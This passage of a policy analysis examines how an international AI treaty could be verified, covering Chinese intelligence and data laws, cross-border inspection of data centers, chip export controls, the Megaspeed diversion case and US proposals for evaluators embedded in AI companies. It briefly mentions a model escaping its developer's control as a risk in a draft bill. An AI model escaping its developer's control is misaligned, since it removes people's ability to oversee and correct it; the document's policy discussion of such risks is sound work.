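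Huawei, the telecommunications company, commissioned a legal opinion from the law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecommunications regulator in 2018. The opinion concluded that Chinese law could not force Huawei to install listening devices or back doors in its equipment. A Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, quoted in the Financial Times in 2019, accepted that organizations must help with intelligence work but said that China asks its companies to obey local laws abroad.

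Huawei also cited a review by the British law firm Clifford Chance. According to Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy*, that review included a warning not to treat it as a legal opinion on Chinese law. *Huawei and the ambiguity of China's intelligence and counter-espionage laws* (Hoffman and Kania, 2018) contrasts Huawei's assurances with Article 7 and stresses how ambiguous its text is.

Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, found the Zhong Lun opinion unconvincing for a more basic reason. In remarks reprinted in the article *Huawei*, he said that China's government "does not recognize any limits" to its power and can pressure companies in many ways besides prosecution. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School similarly argues in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024) that the wording of Article 7 matters little in practice, though he also thinks critics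 read too much into it.

Clarke's argument fits the Didi case better than either side's reading of the statute. It also makes the dispute less important for access inside China, where officials can use several other laws. The dispute matters more for other questions, including whether Beijing could reach computing that Chinese companies run abroad. In an inquiry that ended in a €530 million fine in 2025, TikTok told the Irish Data Protection Commission that Chinese security laws do not apply when staff in China view European data remotely. But TikTok's own assessment of Chinese law described features that prevented the regulator from treating Chinese law as equivalent to EU law.

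The state might also be able to order a company to deceive inspectors. An engineer who received such an order as part of intelligence work would have a legal duty to keep it secret, so Harack and colleagues' doubts about relying on interviews apply especially strongly in China.

### The restrictions on showing data to foreigners

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bans companies from giving data to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval. If the consequences are serious, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 5 million yuan, ten times the maximum for refusing the Chinese police, and can lose its business license. A sensible manager who was unsure about an inspector's authority would therefore refuse entry.

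A treaty on AI could remove much of this risk. Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined, so an AI treaty could set out how inspectors request data and how quickly the authorities must answer. An international agency also may not count as a foreign law enforcement body. But separate rules require a security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad, whoever receives it. Letting inspectors read the records on site would avoid most transfers.

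Secrecy law is harder to deal with. China revised its state secrets law in 2024, and Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, notes that this law and several related ones define national security broadly. The Counter-Espionage Law covers obtaining even unclassified documents or data for foreigners if they are "related to national security and interests". Training records from a leading Chinese developer could easily fall into that category. NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence center, warns that Beijing could treat ordinary business activities as espionage. Chinese implementing legislation would therefore have to protect the inspectors, and the employees who answer their questions, from prosecution.

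Under Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law of 2023, the implementation of a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. The government could use this to refuse any inspection, as a US president could under the chemical weapons Act.

New export controls may also restrict what inspectors outside China can obtain. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a draft published on October 16 covers 23 AI technologies and applies to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. If China adopts the draft, inspectors abroad could probably query a Chinese model over the internet without an export license but could not receive a copy of its weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the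 listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

China has lifted such restrictions when it wanted something in return. For more than a decade, it kept the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, from inspecting the accountants of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American exchanges if China kept blocking inspections. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and that autumn more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong reading audit files they had chosen themselves. In December the board announced that it had received complete access. China then dropped a rule that its own regulators must lead such inspections.

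Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They did not give the inspections as the reason, but leaving reduced the number of sensitive files US inspectors could request later. A frontier developer could not avoid inspection in a similar way under a treaty that covers all training, unless the government can exempt it.

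### How China prepared for chemical inspections

China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, the same month as the United States. Its cabinet, the State Council, had already issued regulations in December 1995, whereas Congress did not yet have its rules ready. The regulations require companies that make, sell or use the listed chemicals to report to the government and submit to official supervision. Companies need a special license to produce most of these chemicals. China later strengthened its criminal law on toxic substances.

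The regulations give a plant's owner no right to refuse inspection, and officials do not need a warrant. An office in the industry ministry deals with the OPCW, whose teams have since visited Chinese sites hundreds of times. There appears to be no public record of a Chinese company turning them away. That absence is weaker evidence of consent than the similar American record, because an American plant manager could have refused without penalty.

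China could probably prepare for AI inspections in the same way. Without a vote of the legislature, the State Council could require owners to register large computing clusters, make licenses conditional on cooperation, and name a ministry to escort the inspectors. Developers already file their algorithms with the government, so registration would fit easily into the existing system.

The chemical precedent is weaker evidence of how much China would let AI inspectors see. The OPCW's routine visits are mostly to commercial plants whose products have long been known. The best AI models are useful to armies and intelligence services, and some of the inspectors might be American. Legislating as quickly as China did in 1995 would not help inspectors if officials later classified the training records.

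### Do legal limits put the United States at a disadvantage?

An opponent of a treaty with China could argue that the American legal system would make the bargain unequal. If China demanded a challenge inspection in Texas, the developer could refuse, and under a law like the chemical weapons Act the US government would then need evidence of a crime. If the United States demanded one in Hangzhou, a single order from the Chinese government would be enough to get the inspectors in. A judge's decision could put the United States in breach of the treaty, while China built up a record of prompt cooperation.

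This objection is weak for routine inspections, where a judge would have little room to refuse a warrant, but much stronger for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A constitutional clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention could keep the United States from breaching its treaty obligations, but it would not give inspectors access to the site.

Beijing's power to make a company admit inspectors also helps it hide a violation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret program to make them, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency. Western governments learned of the program's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case shows that a state that controls its laboratories, courts and newspapers can keep a large program secret for years. It is not evidence that the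 Soviet Union could have fooled inspectors, because the treaty did not provide for inspections.

The US government would find it harder to cheat through a private developer. The company could sue, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, and that case put details of Anthropic's classified work on the public record. Employees can speak to journalists or Congress, and listed companies must disclose major spending to investors. The political scientist Charles Lipson argued in *Reliable Partners* (2003) that such openness makes democracies more dependable treaty partners, because others can see how they make decisions and whether they keep their promises.

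But American institutions can also keep secrets. From 2006 a US court secretly approved orders that made phone companies hand over records of most Americans' calls. The companies could not reveal the orders, and the public learned of them only when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked one in 2013. Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that a secret training run in a classified data hall would come to light any sooner.

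Independent courts make American compliance more believable mainly when a developer does not want to help the government cheat, and they offer less reassurance about a willing contractor doing classified work. On balance, the legal limits slow the United States somewhat, though Congress could recover much of the lost time with a good warrant procedure. China has the harder problem. A new regulation can order companies to admit inspectors, but a company's silence would still not be convincing evidence that the government is complying. China would have to offer other evidence, such as letting inspectors choose sites at random, keep meters running between visits and compare the chips they find with manufacturers' sales records.

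## AI computing hosted in other countries

Chinese officials can inspect a data center in Hangzhou without another government's permission, but they need Malaysia's permission to inspect one that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia. American officials face the same limit abroad. When a developer trains a model in another country, the government that can inspect the data center is often not the one that can require the developer to explain what it was doing.

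### Where a state may send officials, and whom it may order

A state may apply its laws to conduct abroad if it has a real connection to that conduct, for instance because its own companies are involved. It may not send officials to enforce those laws in another state without that state's consent. Both rules appear in the *Lotus* case (1927). A French steamship sank a Turkish ship on the high seas, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer once the steamship reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice allowed the prosecution because Turkey had acted within its own territory, but added that a state may not exercise "its power in any form" on foreign territory unless a rule permits it.

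An American regulator with the right statute can therefore order a company in Seattle to produce usage records from its data center in Abu Dhabi and punish the company if it refuses. Without the consent of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), sending someone to count the chips would probably violate the UAE's sovereignty, even if the company had invited the visit.

American constitutional limits are weaker abroad. A federal appeals court held in *In re Terrorist Bombings* (2008) that US agents did not need a warrant to search an American citizen's home in Kenya, although the search still had to be reasonable. If UAE officials search a building under their own law, the Fourth Amendment usually does not apply at all. So a treaty inspection in Abu Dhabi could face fewer American legal obstacles than one in Virginia, if the UAE supported it.

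### How treaties describe the places they cover

Arms control treaties use different phrases for the places and activities a state is responsible for, and the choice of phrase affects which states would be responsible for a cluster that an American cloud provider runs in the UAE.

| Wording | Where it appears | Who answers for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A state's "territory" | Many treaties, often with other phrases | The UAE |
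| Places under a state's "jurisdiction or control" | Chemical Weapons Convention, on challenge inspections | The UAE; the United States only if it controls the site, which a private lease probably does not show |
| Activities under a state's control "anywhere" | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The UAE; also the United States if its government directs the work |

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to extend its criminal law to its citizens' conduct abroad, but only for "natural persons". The United States must punish an American chemist who makes nerve agent in the UAE, but the Convention does not require it to punish an American company that does the same. This gap would matter more for AI because a company would normally own or rent the chips, so an AI treaty should cover companies too.

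Arms control agreements have provided for inspections of one state's facilities on another's territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, but many of the American missiles were in Western Europe. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany so that Soviet inspectors could visit the bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention itself requires member states to facilitate inspections of other members' facilities on their territory.

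An AI treaty could split the duties the same way. The host state would admit inspectors to the building, and the company's home state would require the company to hand over records. If the host state had not joined the treaty, the home state could forbid its companies from putting large clusters there.

### Ordering companies to produce records held abroad

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account in a drug trafficking case. Microsoft handed over the account data it held in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored in Dublin. It argued that the Stored Communications Act did not apply abroad. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its offices in the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland. An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016.

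Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act while the case was before the Supreme Court. The Act requires communications and cloud companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Officials still need the same kind of warrant, court order or subpoena as before, and they get only what the provider has, which may be files it cannot decrypt.

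Officials can then turn to the developer. American courts ordered companies to produce foreign records under ordinary subpoenas long before the CLOUD Act. An American parent company usually must also produce its foreign subsidiary's files if it can get them in the normal course of business. It is harder to get a foreign parent's files through its American subsidiary, because a small subsidiary rarely controls them.

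### Laws that forbid companies to comply

Some countries make it illegal to obey a foreign government's order to disclose information. Since 1968, France has forbidden companies to give foreign authorities commercial or technical documents for use as evidence, unless a treaty allows it. China's Data Security Law and Article 48 of the GDPR also restrict disclosure to foreign authorities. The EU's Data Act of 2023 adds a similar rule for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. That rule could cover chip usage records and model weights, which the GDPR mostly does not cover.

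American courts do not treat foreign laws against disclosure as a complete excuse for withholding evidence. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not take away an American court's power to order a French company to produce evidence. Judges weigh how important and specific the request is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and what each country has at stake. In 1984 an appeals court upheld a fine of $1.825 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, which had been slow to produce records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their disclosure.

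The company then has to choose which country's law to break. In some cases, the CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court to cancel or change a demand that would violate the law of a country with a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the UAE and Ireland do not appear to. An AI treaty could avoid the conflict by requiring every member to lift its blocking laws for inspectors' requests.

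### Export licenses and end-use checks

US export law still applies to American chips after they leave the country. A foreign owner may need permission to resell them or change their use, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions to a license. For example, a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. A license could also require the buyer to declare its chips, install meters and admit inspectors. The buyer would agree to these terms to get the chips, so the United States would not need to extend its power of entry abroad.

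BIS, which enforces these rules, uses end-use checks to see whether goods are where the buyer promised. Its officers, posted in several cities including Dubai and Singapore, visit the buyer, look for the goods and ask what they are for. They need the host government's consent because they are on foreign soil.

BIS can still respond to a refusal by restricting exports. Under a policy adopted in October 2022, if a government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List, which makes American exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Entity List, which usually means the company can no longer buy controlled American goods. BIS also penalizes companies that obstruct checks themselves. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists a firm partly for "dilatory, evasive, or misleading behavior" that prevented checks or made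 them inaccurate.

This pressure works on anyone who needs more American chips or spare parts. It works less well on a company that already has enough chips for a forbidden training run, and it would weaken if Chinese chips caught up with American ones.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, a Chinese company could legally rent computing power that it could not buy. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But a company headquartered in China needs a license to receive advanced chips, even at a site outside China. BIS repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm.

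A new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Anyone who exports, resells or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The license requirement also applies when a data center changes to that use later.
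- The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count together.
- Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.
- Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

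The threshold is low for commercial AI but high for the treaties that researchers have proposed. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 operations, which 760 H100s would reach in about 15 days at the speeds they assume. The rule also removes an export control category for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, so BIS has a weaker basis for asking where a developer sent a finished model.

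The rule controls what the chips are used for, so it doesn't have to treat remote access as an export. Congress may give BIS a more direct power. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *HR 2683 Passes in House*, 2026). It went to the Senate and has not become law.

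### Who is the customer?

The November rule depends on knowing who rents the chips and where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, but no general US rule requires cloud providers to find out. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 that would have required providers to verify foreign customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same and report some training runs of large models, according to Crowell & Moring. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the department does not appear to have finalized it since.

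The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse but not require them to, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A treaty agency would need more than voluntary reporting, because someone splitting a forbidden run among several front companies would choose providers that ask few questions.

Congress is closer to a decision on the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a version passed by a House committee in March lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site as one option. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic visits give a cheater time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. That is right if the dates are predictable, but the Commerce Department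 could choose them at random. American officials conducting such audits would still need the host country's consent.

The chip can also exchange signals with servers at known locations, which estimate its distance from the response time. This needs no visit, though Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Nvidia's industry association had called the mandates "potentially infeasible", but Nvidia privately told the bill's cosponsor Bill Foster that it could build such safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

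The bill is one of three on chip security that senators considered adding to the annual defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export measures for that package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has not yet passed the package.

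### What officials could verify about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia in less than three years. US investigators suspect it of diverting some of the chips to China. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than its known data centers seemed to contain, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

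The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice On Megaspeed* (2026) gives the official timeline. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers conducted an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation.

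Demanding records from Nvidia was relatively easy because it is an American company and export law requires it to keep them. Those records could show how many chips Megaspeed had bought, but not where the chips were a year later.

The agents needed Singapore's help for the visit, but Singapore's officers have no authority in other countries. Megaspeed has its headquarters in Singapore (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*), but its main data centers are in Malaysia, according to Thairath. The two departments did not specify which site the agents visited or whether they counted any chips. The agents would have needed Malaysia's cooperation for a full count and China's to trace a missing chip there.

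Singapore had already faced this problem in a separate fraud case. Servers that probably contained Nvidia chips had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. In March 2025, minister K. Shanmugam told reporters that his government did not know whether the servers had stayed there. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had to ask Malaysia and the United States for information.

Commerce paused its own Megaspeed inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Later that month, Commerce added Megaspeed and six suspected affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. Four departments had wanted the listing for months, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026).

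The United States can list a company without a criminal conviction or a foreign government's permission, so listing was the strongest step it could take alone. Listing can stop new sales, but it cannot show what happened to chips already sold. A treaty agency with a right to visit data centers in every member state could have compared Nvidia's sales records with a count of the chips in Malaysia within weeks. The agency would still have needed access in China to prove where any missing chips went.

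### Terms for data centers in the Gulf

The United States has approved large chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia but has published few of the conditions. The most detailed public terms are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which describes a program for trusted foreign data centers. A data center in the program could receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, it had to describe its customers and security, report regularly and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. The United States wanted assurances from the host government as well as the company's agreement.

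In May 2025 the United States and the UAE announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The US government said American companies would operate the campus's data centers, and the UAE promised strong protections against diversion. That November the Commerce Department approved sales of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. No public document appears to give US officials a standing right to enter these sites, and none mentions treaty inspectors.

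Data centers in the Gulf states would be a good place to test inspection terms, because those states want more chips and the United States controls the supply. But the conditions on US export licenses serve American security and usually aim to keep China out. China would not accept reports from US officials as proof that American developers in Abu Dhabi were obeying a treaty, so the treaty would need to include its own right of access to the data centers.

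### A model trained in the UAE for an Irish subsidiary

Suppose an American developer trains a model on an American cloud provider's servers in Abu Dhabi. The developer's subsidiary in Dublin owns the finished model and sells it in Europe. The table shows who could act under existing law if a government wanted to know how much computation the training took.

| Power | State best placed to act | Against whom | What could block it |
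|---|---|---|---|
| Entering premises | UAE | The cloud provider and any local owner of the building | The UAE's refusal, or a security exclusion |
| Demanding documents | United States | The developer and the cloud provider | No statute that fits the purpose; blocking laws in Europe or the UAE |
| Taking testimony | United States, for staff at home; UAE and Ireland, for staff there | Engineers, technicians and directors | Witnesses who live in another country |
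| Testing a model | EU, through the European Commission | The company that puts the model on the EU market | A developer that keeps the model off that market |

UAE officials could enter the data hall, but the developer's engineers may run everything from California, and the technicians on site may know only how to replace a faulty chip. The United States could make the provider admit American officials as a condition of its export license, but the UAE would still have to let them into the country to inspect.

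U.S. officials have the most leverage to obtain documents because both companies are headquartered in the United States. They could answer the question without a visit by combining the provider's usage records with the developer's training records. They would still have to find a statute that covers the inquiry, and none was written to enforce a limit on training. The European Commission could demand the declared training figure under the AI Act, which applies because the model is on sale in Europe, but it would have trouble checking the figure against servers in Abu Dhabi.

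Witnesses are the most scattered source of information. A US court can summon people in the United States and, in some cases, American citizens abroad. It cannot compel an Indian technician who lives in Abu Dhabi or an Irish director in Dublin to testify, so it would have to ask the UAE or Irish authorities for help. The technician's right to stay in the UAE may also depend on the employer, which is a reason to doubt testimony given there.

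The Commission has the clearest power to test the model and could do so remotely, wherever the weights are stored. Its legal position would be weaker if the developer withdrew the model from Europe before the test, and no existing US law clearly requires the developer to provide access.

Staff at the developer's California office could delete logs stored in Abu Dhabi while inspectors waited for permission to enter the UAE. US officials should therefore order both companies to preserve their records before anyone asks the UAE for access.

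## Inspectors stationed permanently inside companies

A large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in an afternoon, so inspectors who visit twice a year would almost certainly miss it. One alternative is to keep inspectors inside the company all year. The US government already does this at nuclear power plants, large banks and slaughterhouses, most of which are private businesses.

### Three working models

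| | Nuclear power plants | Large banks | Meat and poultry plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Mainly the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve | Food Safety and Inspection Service |
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Act and NRC rules for license holders | National Bank Act and other banking laws | Federal Meat Inspection Act and its poultry equivalent |
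| Staff and sites | Usually at least two residents at each of about 55 plants | Dozens at each of the largest banks | Roughly 7,000 inspection staff for more than 6,000 plants |
| What they may see | Whatever regular employees may see | All the bank's affairs | Every part of the plant, day or night |
| Whom they report to | An NRC regional office | The examiner in charge, then the agency | A district office |
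| What they can stop | Nothing alone, but the NRC can order an immediate shutdown | Nothing alone, but the agency can ban a practice or remove executives | Production lines and suspect meat |

The NRC's rules come closest to what an AI inspector would need. A nuclear plant's owner must provide an office for resident inspectors and give them "immediate unfettered access", subject to the usual security and safety checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

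Bank examiners can question officers under oath. A bank can also show them confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others in court. AI developers would probably want the same protection. The NRC publishes most of its inspection reports, while banking regulators keep theirs secret and generally forbid banks to reveal them. Secrecy makes it easier for companies to be candid, but a foreign government would learn nothing from secret reports unless a treaty required the United States to share them.

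Meat inspectors have the most immediate power. They normally visit plants that only process meat at least once per shift, but a slaughterhouse may not operate without inspectors to check animals before slaughter and carcasses afterwards. A shortage of inspectors can therefore close a plant that has done nothing wrong. When inspectors faced being sent home because of budget cuts in 2013, Congress quickly provided $55 million to keep them at work. A similar rule for AI would let a government halt training by not hiring enough inspectors.

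### Why permanent presence needs no warrant

The owner of a nuclear plant accepts inspectors as a condition of its license, and a national bank accepts them with its charter. A meat company applies for federal inspection because it generally cannot sell uninspected meat across state lines. If one of these companies shuts inspectors out, the agency can revoke its permission to operate, so officials seldom need a court order to enter. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning about licensed gun dealers in *Biswell*.

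Most frontier developers hold no license of this kind. SpaceX needs federal licenses to launch rockets, but a court would be unlikely to accept those licenses as grounds for putting an inspector in its data centers. In *Frost v. Railroad Commission* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a trucking company give up constitutional rights as a condition of using public highways. A license condition is easier to defend if it serves the purpose of the license, as a resident inspector at a nuclear reactor does.

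Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime, but it would not cover a company that trained an AI model only for its own use. Congress could cover such a company by requiring a license for training runs above a certain size, which would also give inspectors a reason to be present from the start.

A license for large clusters would instead bind the cloud provider, which would have to write the inspector's access into its contracts with developers. Another route is the Bank Service Company Act, which lets regulators examine companies that do certain work for banks. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon facility in Virginia that year. Amazon let them read some documents on its laptops but did not let them take anything away.

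Warrants would be a poor substitute for a license because a resident inspector decides each day what to look at, and administrative warrants are meant to limit that kind of discretion. Without a license, Congress would have to rely on the *Burger* test or on the company's consent.

### What residents caught and what they missed

In 2010, NRC inspectors found that the Fort Calhoun nuclear plant in Nebraska was not properly prepared for a severe flood. The owner disputed the finding but improved the plant's defenses. The next summer the Missouri River surrounded the plant for weeks, and the reactor stayed safe. The old defenses might have held too, but the inspectors had identified a real danger a year before the flood.

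The best-known failure was at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the cooling water. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, concluded in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognized how important they were or fully passed them on.

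NRC headquarters had also suspected that plants of this type might have cracks, and had prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection by the end of 2001. It instead let the owner keep the plant running until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision. Better resident inspectors alone would therefore not have solved the problem.

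Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank noticed many of its weaknesses but did not prevent its collapse in March 2023. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had underestimated the danger as the bank grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Customers then withdrew $42 billion in one day. An AI regulator could have even less time to act on a resident inspector's warning.

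In the year before a 2024 listeria outbreak that killed 10 people, meat inspectors recorded 69 violations at a Boar's Head plant in Virginia, including mold and insects. The plant kept operating until after the outbreak began, even though the inspectors had ample access and the government had the power to suspend production. An AI law could specify in advance which findings require officials to halt a training run, and how soon, to reduce the risk that they don't act in time.

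Resident inspectors also cannot watch everything. About 110 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve worked at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in London lost the bank about $6 billion, but none of the examiners sat with the office responsible. An inspector who works 40 hours a week is present for 24% of the time a data center runs. Meters and automatic records would have to cover the rest.

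### Capture and rotation

Inspectors who spend years in one company may come to see its problems as its managers do. Economists call this regulatory capture. In a 2009 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Columbia finance professor David Beim found that the New York Fed's examiners were too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up.

Agencies try to prevent regulatory capture by rotating inspectors. The NRC has generally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, and the OCC has limited the examiners who lead its teams at large banks to five. Senior bank examiners must also wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. A similar waiting period may matter more than rotation for AI inspectors, because they could earn far more at a developer.

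Regulators lose knowledge of a company when they rotate its inspectors. When Silicon Valley Bank grew large enough for stricter supervision in 2021, a new Federal Reserve team took over and did not issue its first full rating until August 2022. A new inspector at an AI company might need months to understand its software, and by then the company might be training a different model. Overlapping terms would help, because one inspector would stay when another leaves.

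An inspector's employer can also affect how strict the inspector is. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues studied American banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn on a fixed schedule (*Inconsistent Regulators*, 2014). Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Both groups examined the same banks, so differences between banks cannot easily explain the gap. A state that hosts a few very large AI companies might face similar pressure to be lenient.

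### The proposals for AI companies

Three American proposals from late 2026 would place evaluators inside frontier developers.

| | SAFE AI Act draft | California's Assure Act | Dario Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the evaluator | The federal government | Outside auditing organizations | Probably independent organizations |
| Access | Models, before the company uses or releases them | A place inside major AI companies | "Roughly employee-like" |
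| Who gets the findings | Presumably the Commerce Department | Presumably the state | Regulators |
| Who can stop the company | The Commerce Secretary | State officials, in an emergency | The government, after a defined process |

None of these plans appears to let the evaluator stop anything by acting alone. In that respect they resemble nuclear and bank supervision more than meat inspection.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power goes into them. It could require a set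 level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

This is the only one of the three that clearly puts government employees inside the company. Its power to limit computing could also help enforce a treaty. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), violations would carry civil penalties, and emergency orders would be for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months. Testing a model before the company uses it may also be too late for a treaty that limits training, because the training run would already be over.

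California lawmakers introduced the **Assure Act** in early December. The bill would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). In an emergency, state officials could stop a company from training a model, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. A power to stop training would be more useful for enforcing a treaty limit than a power over releases, if exceeding the limit counted as an emergency.

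In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets criteria for independent verification organizations and another that creates a register of AI auditors. The register must open by January 2029, and after that date unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

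Auditors in San Francisco could reach many of the most important records, because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. California could not send auditors into a data center in Texas without permission from Texas or the company, so they would depend on remote access to the machines.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out five principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators access to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies or licensed private organizations would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

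"Employee-like" access is close to the NRC's standard, but it is vaguer at an AI company, where most employees cannot copy the weights or see every project. A statute would have to specify which employees' access the evaluator gets. Access to safety practices also may not include the usage records that a treaty inspector would need to measure a training run.

The plan goes well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a few weeks earlier. Under that draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government could not have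 blocked a model just because its training run exceeded a treaty limit.

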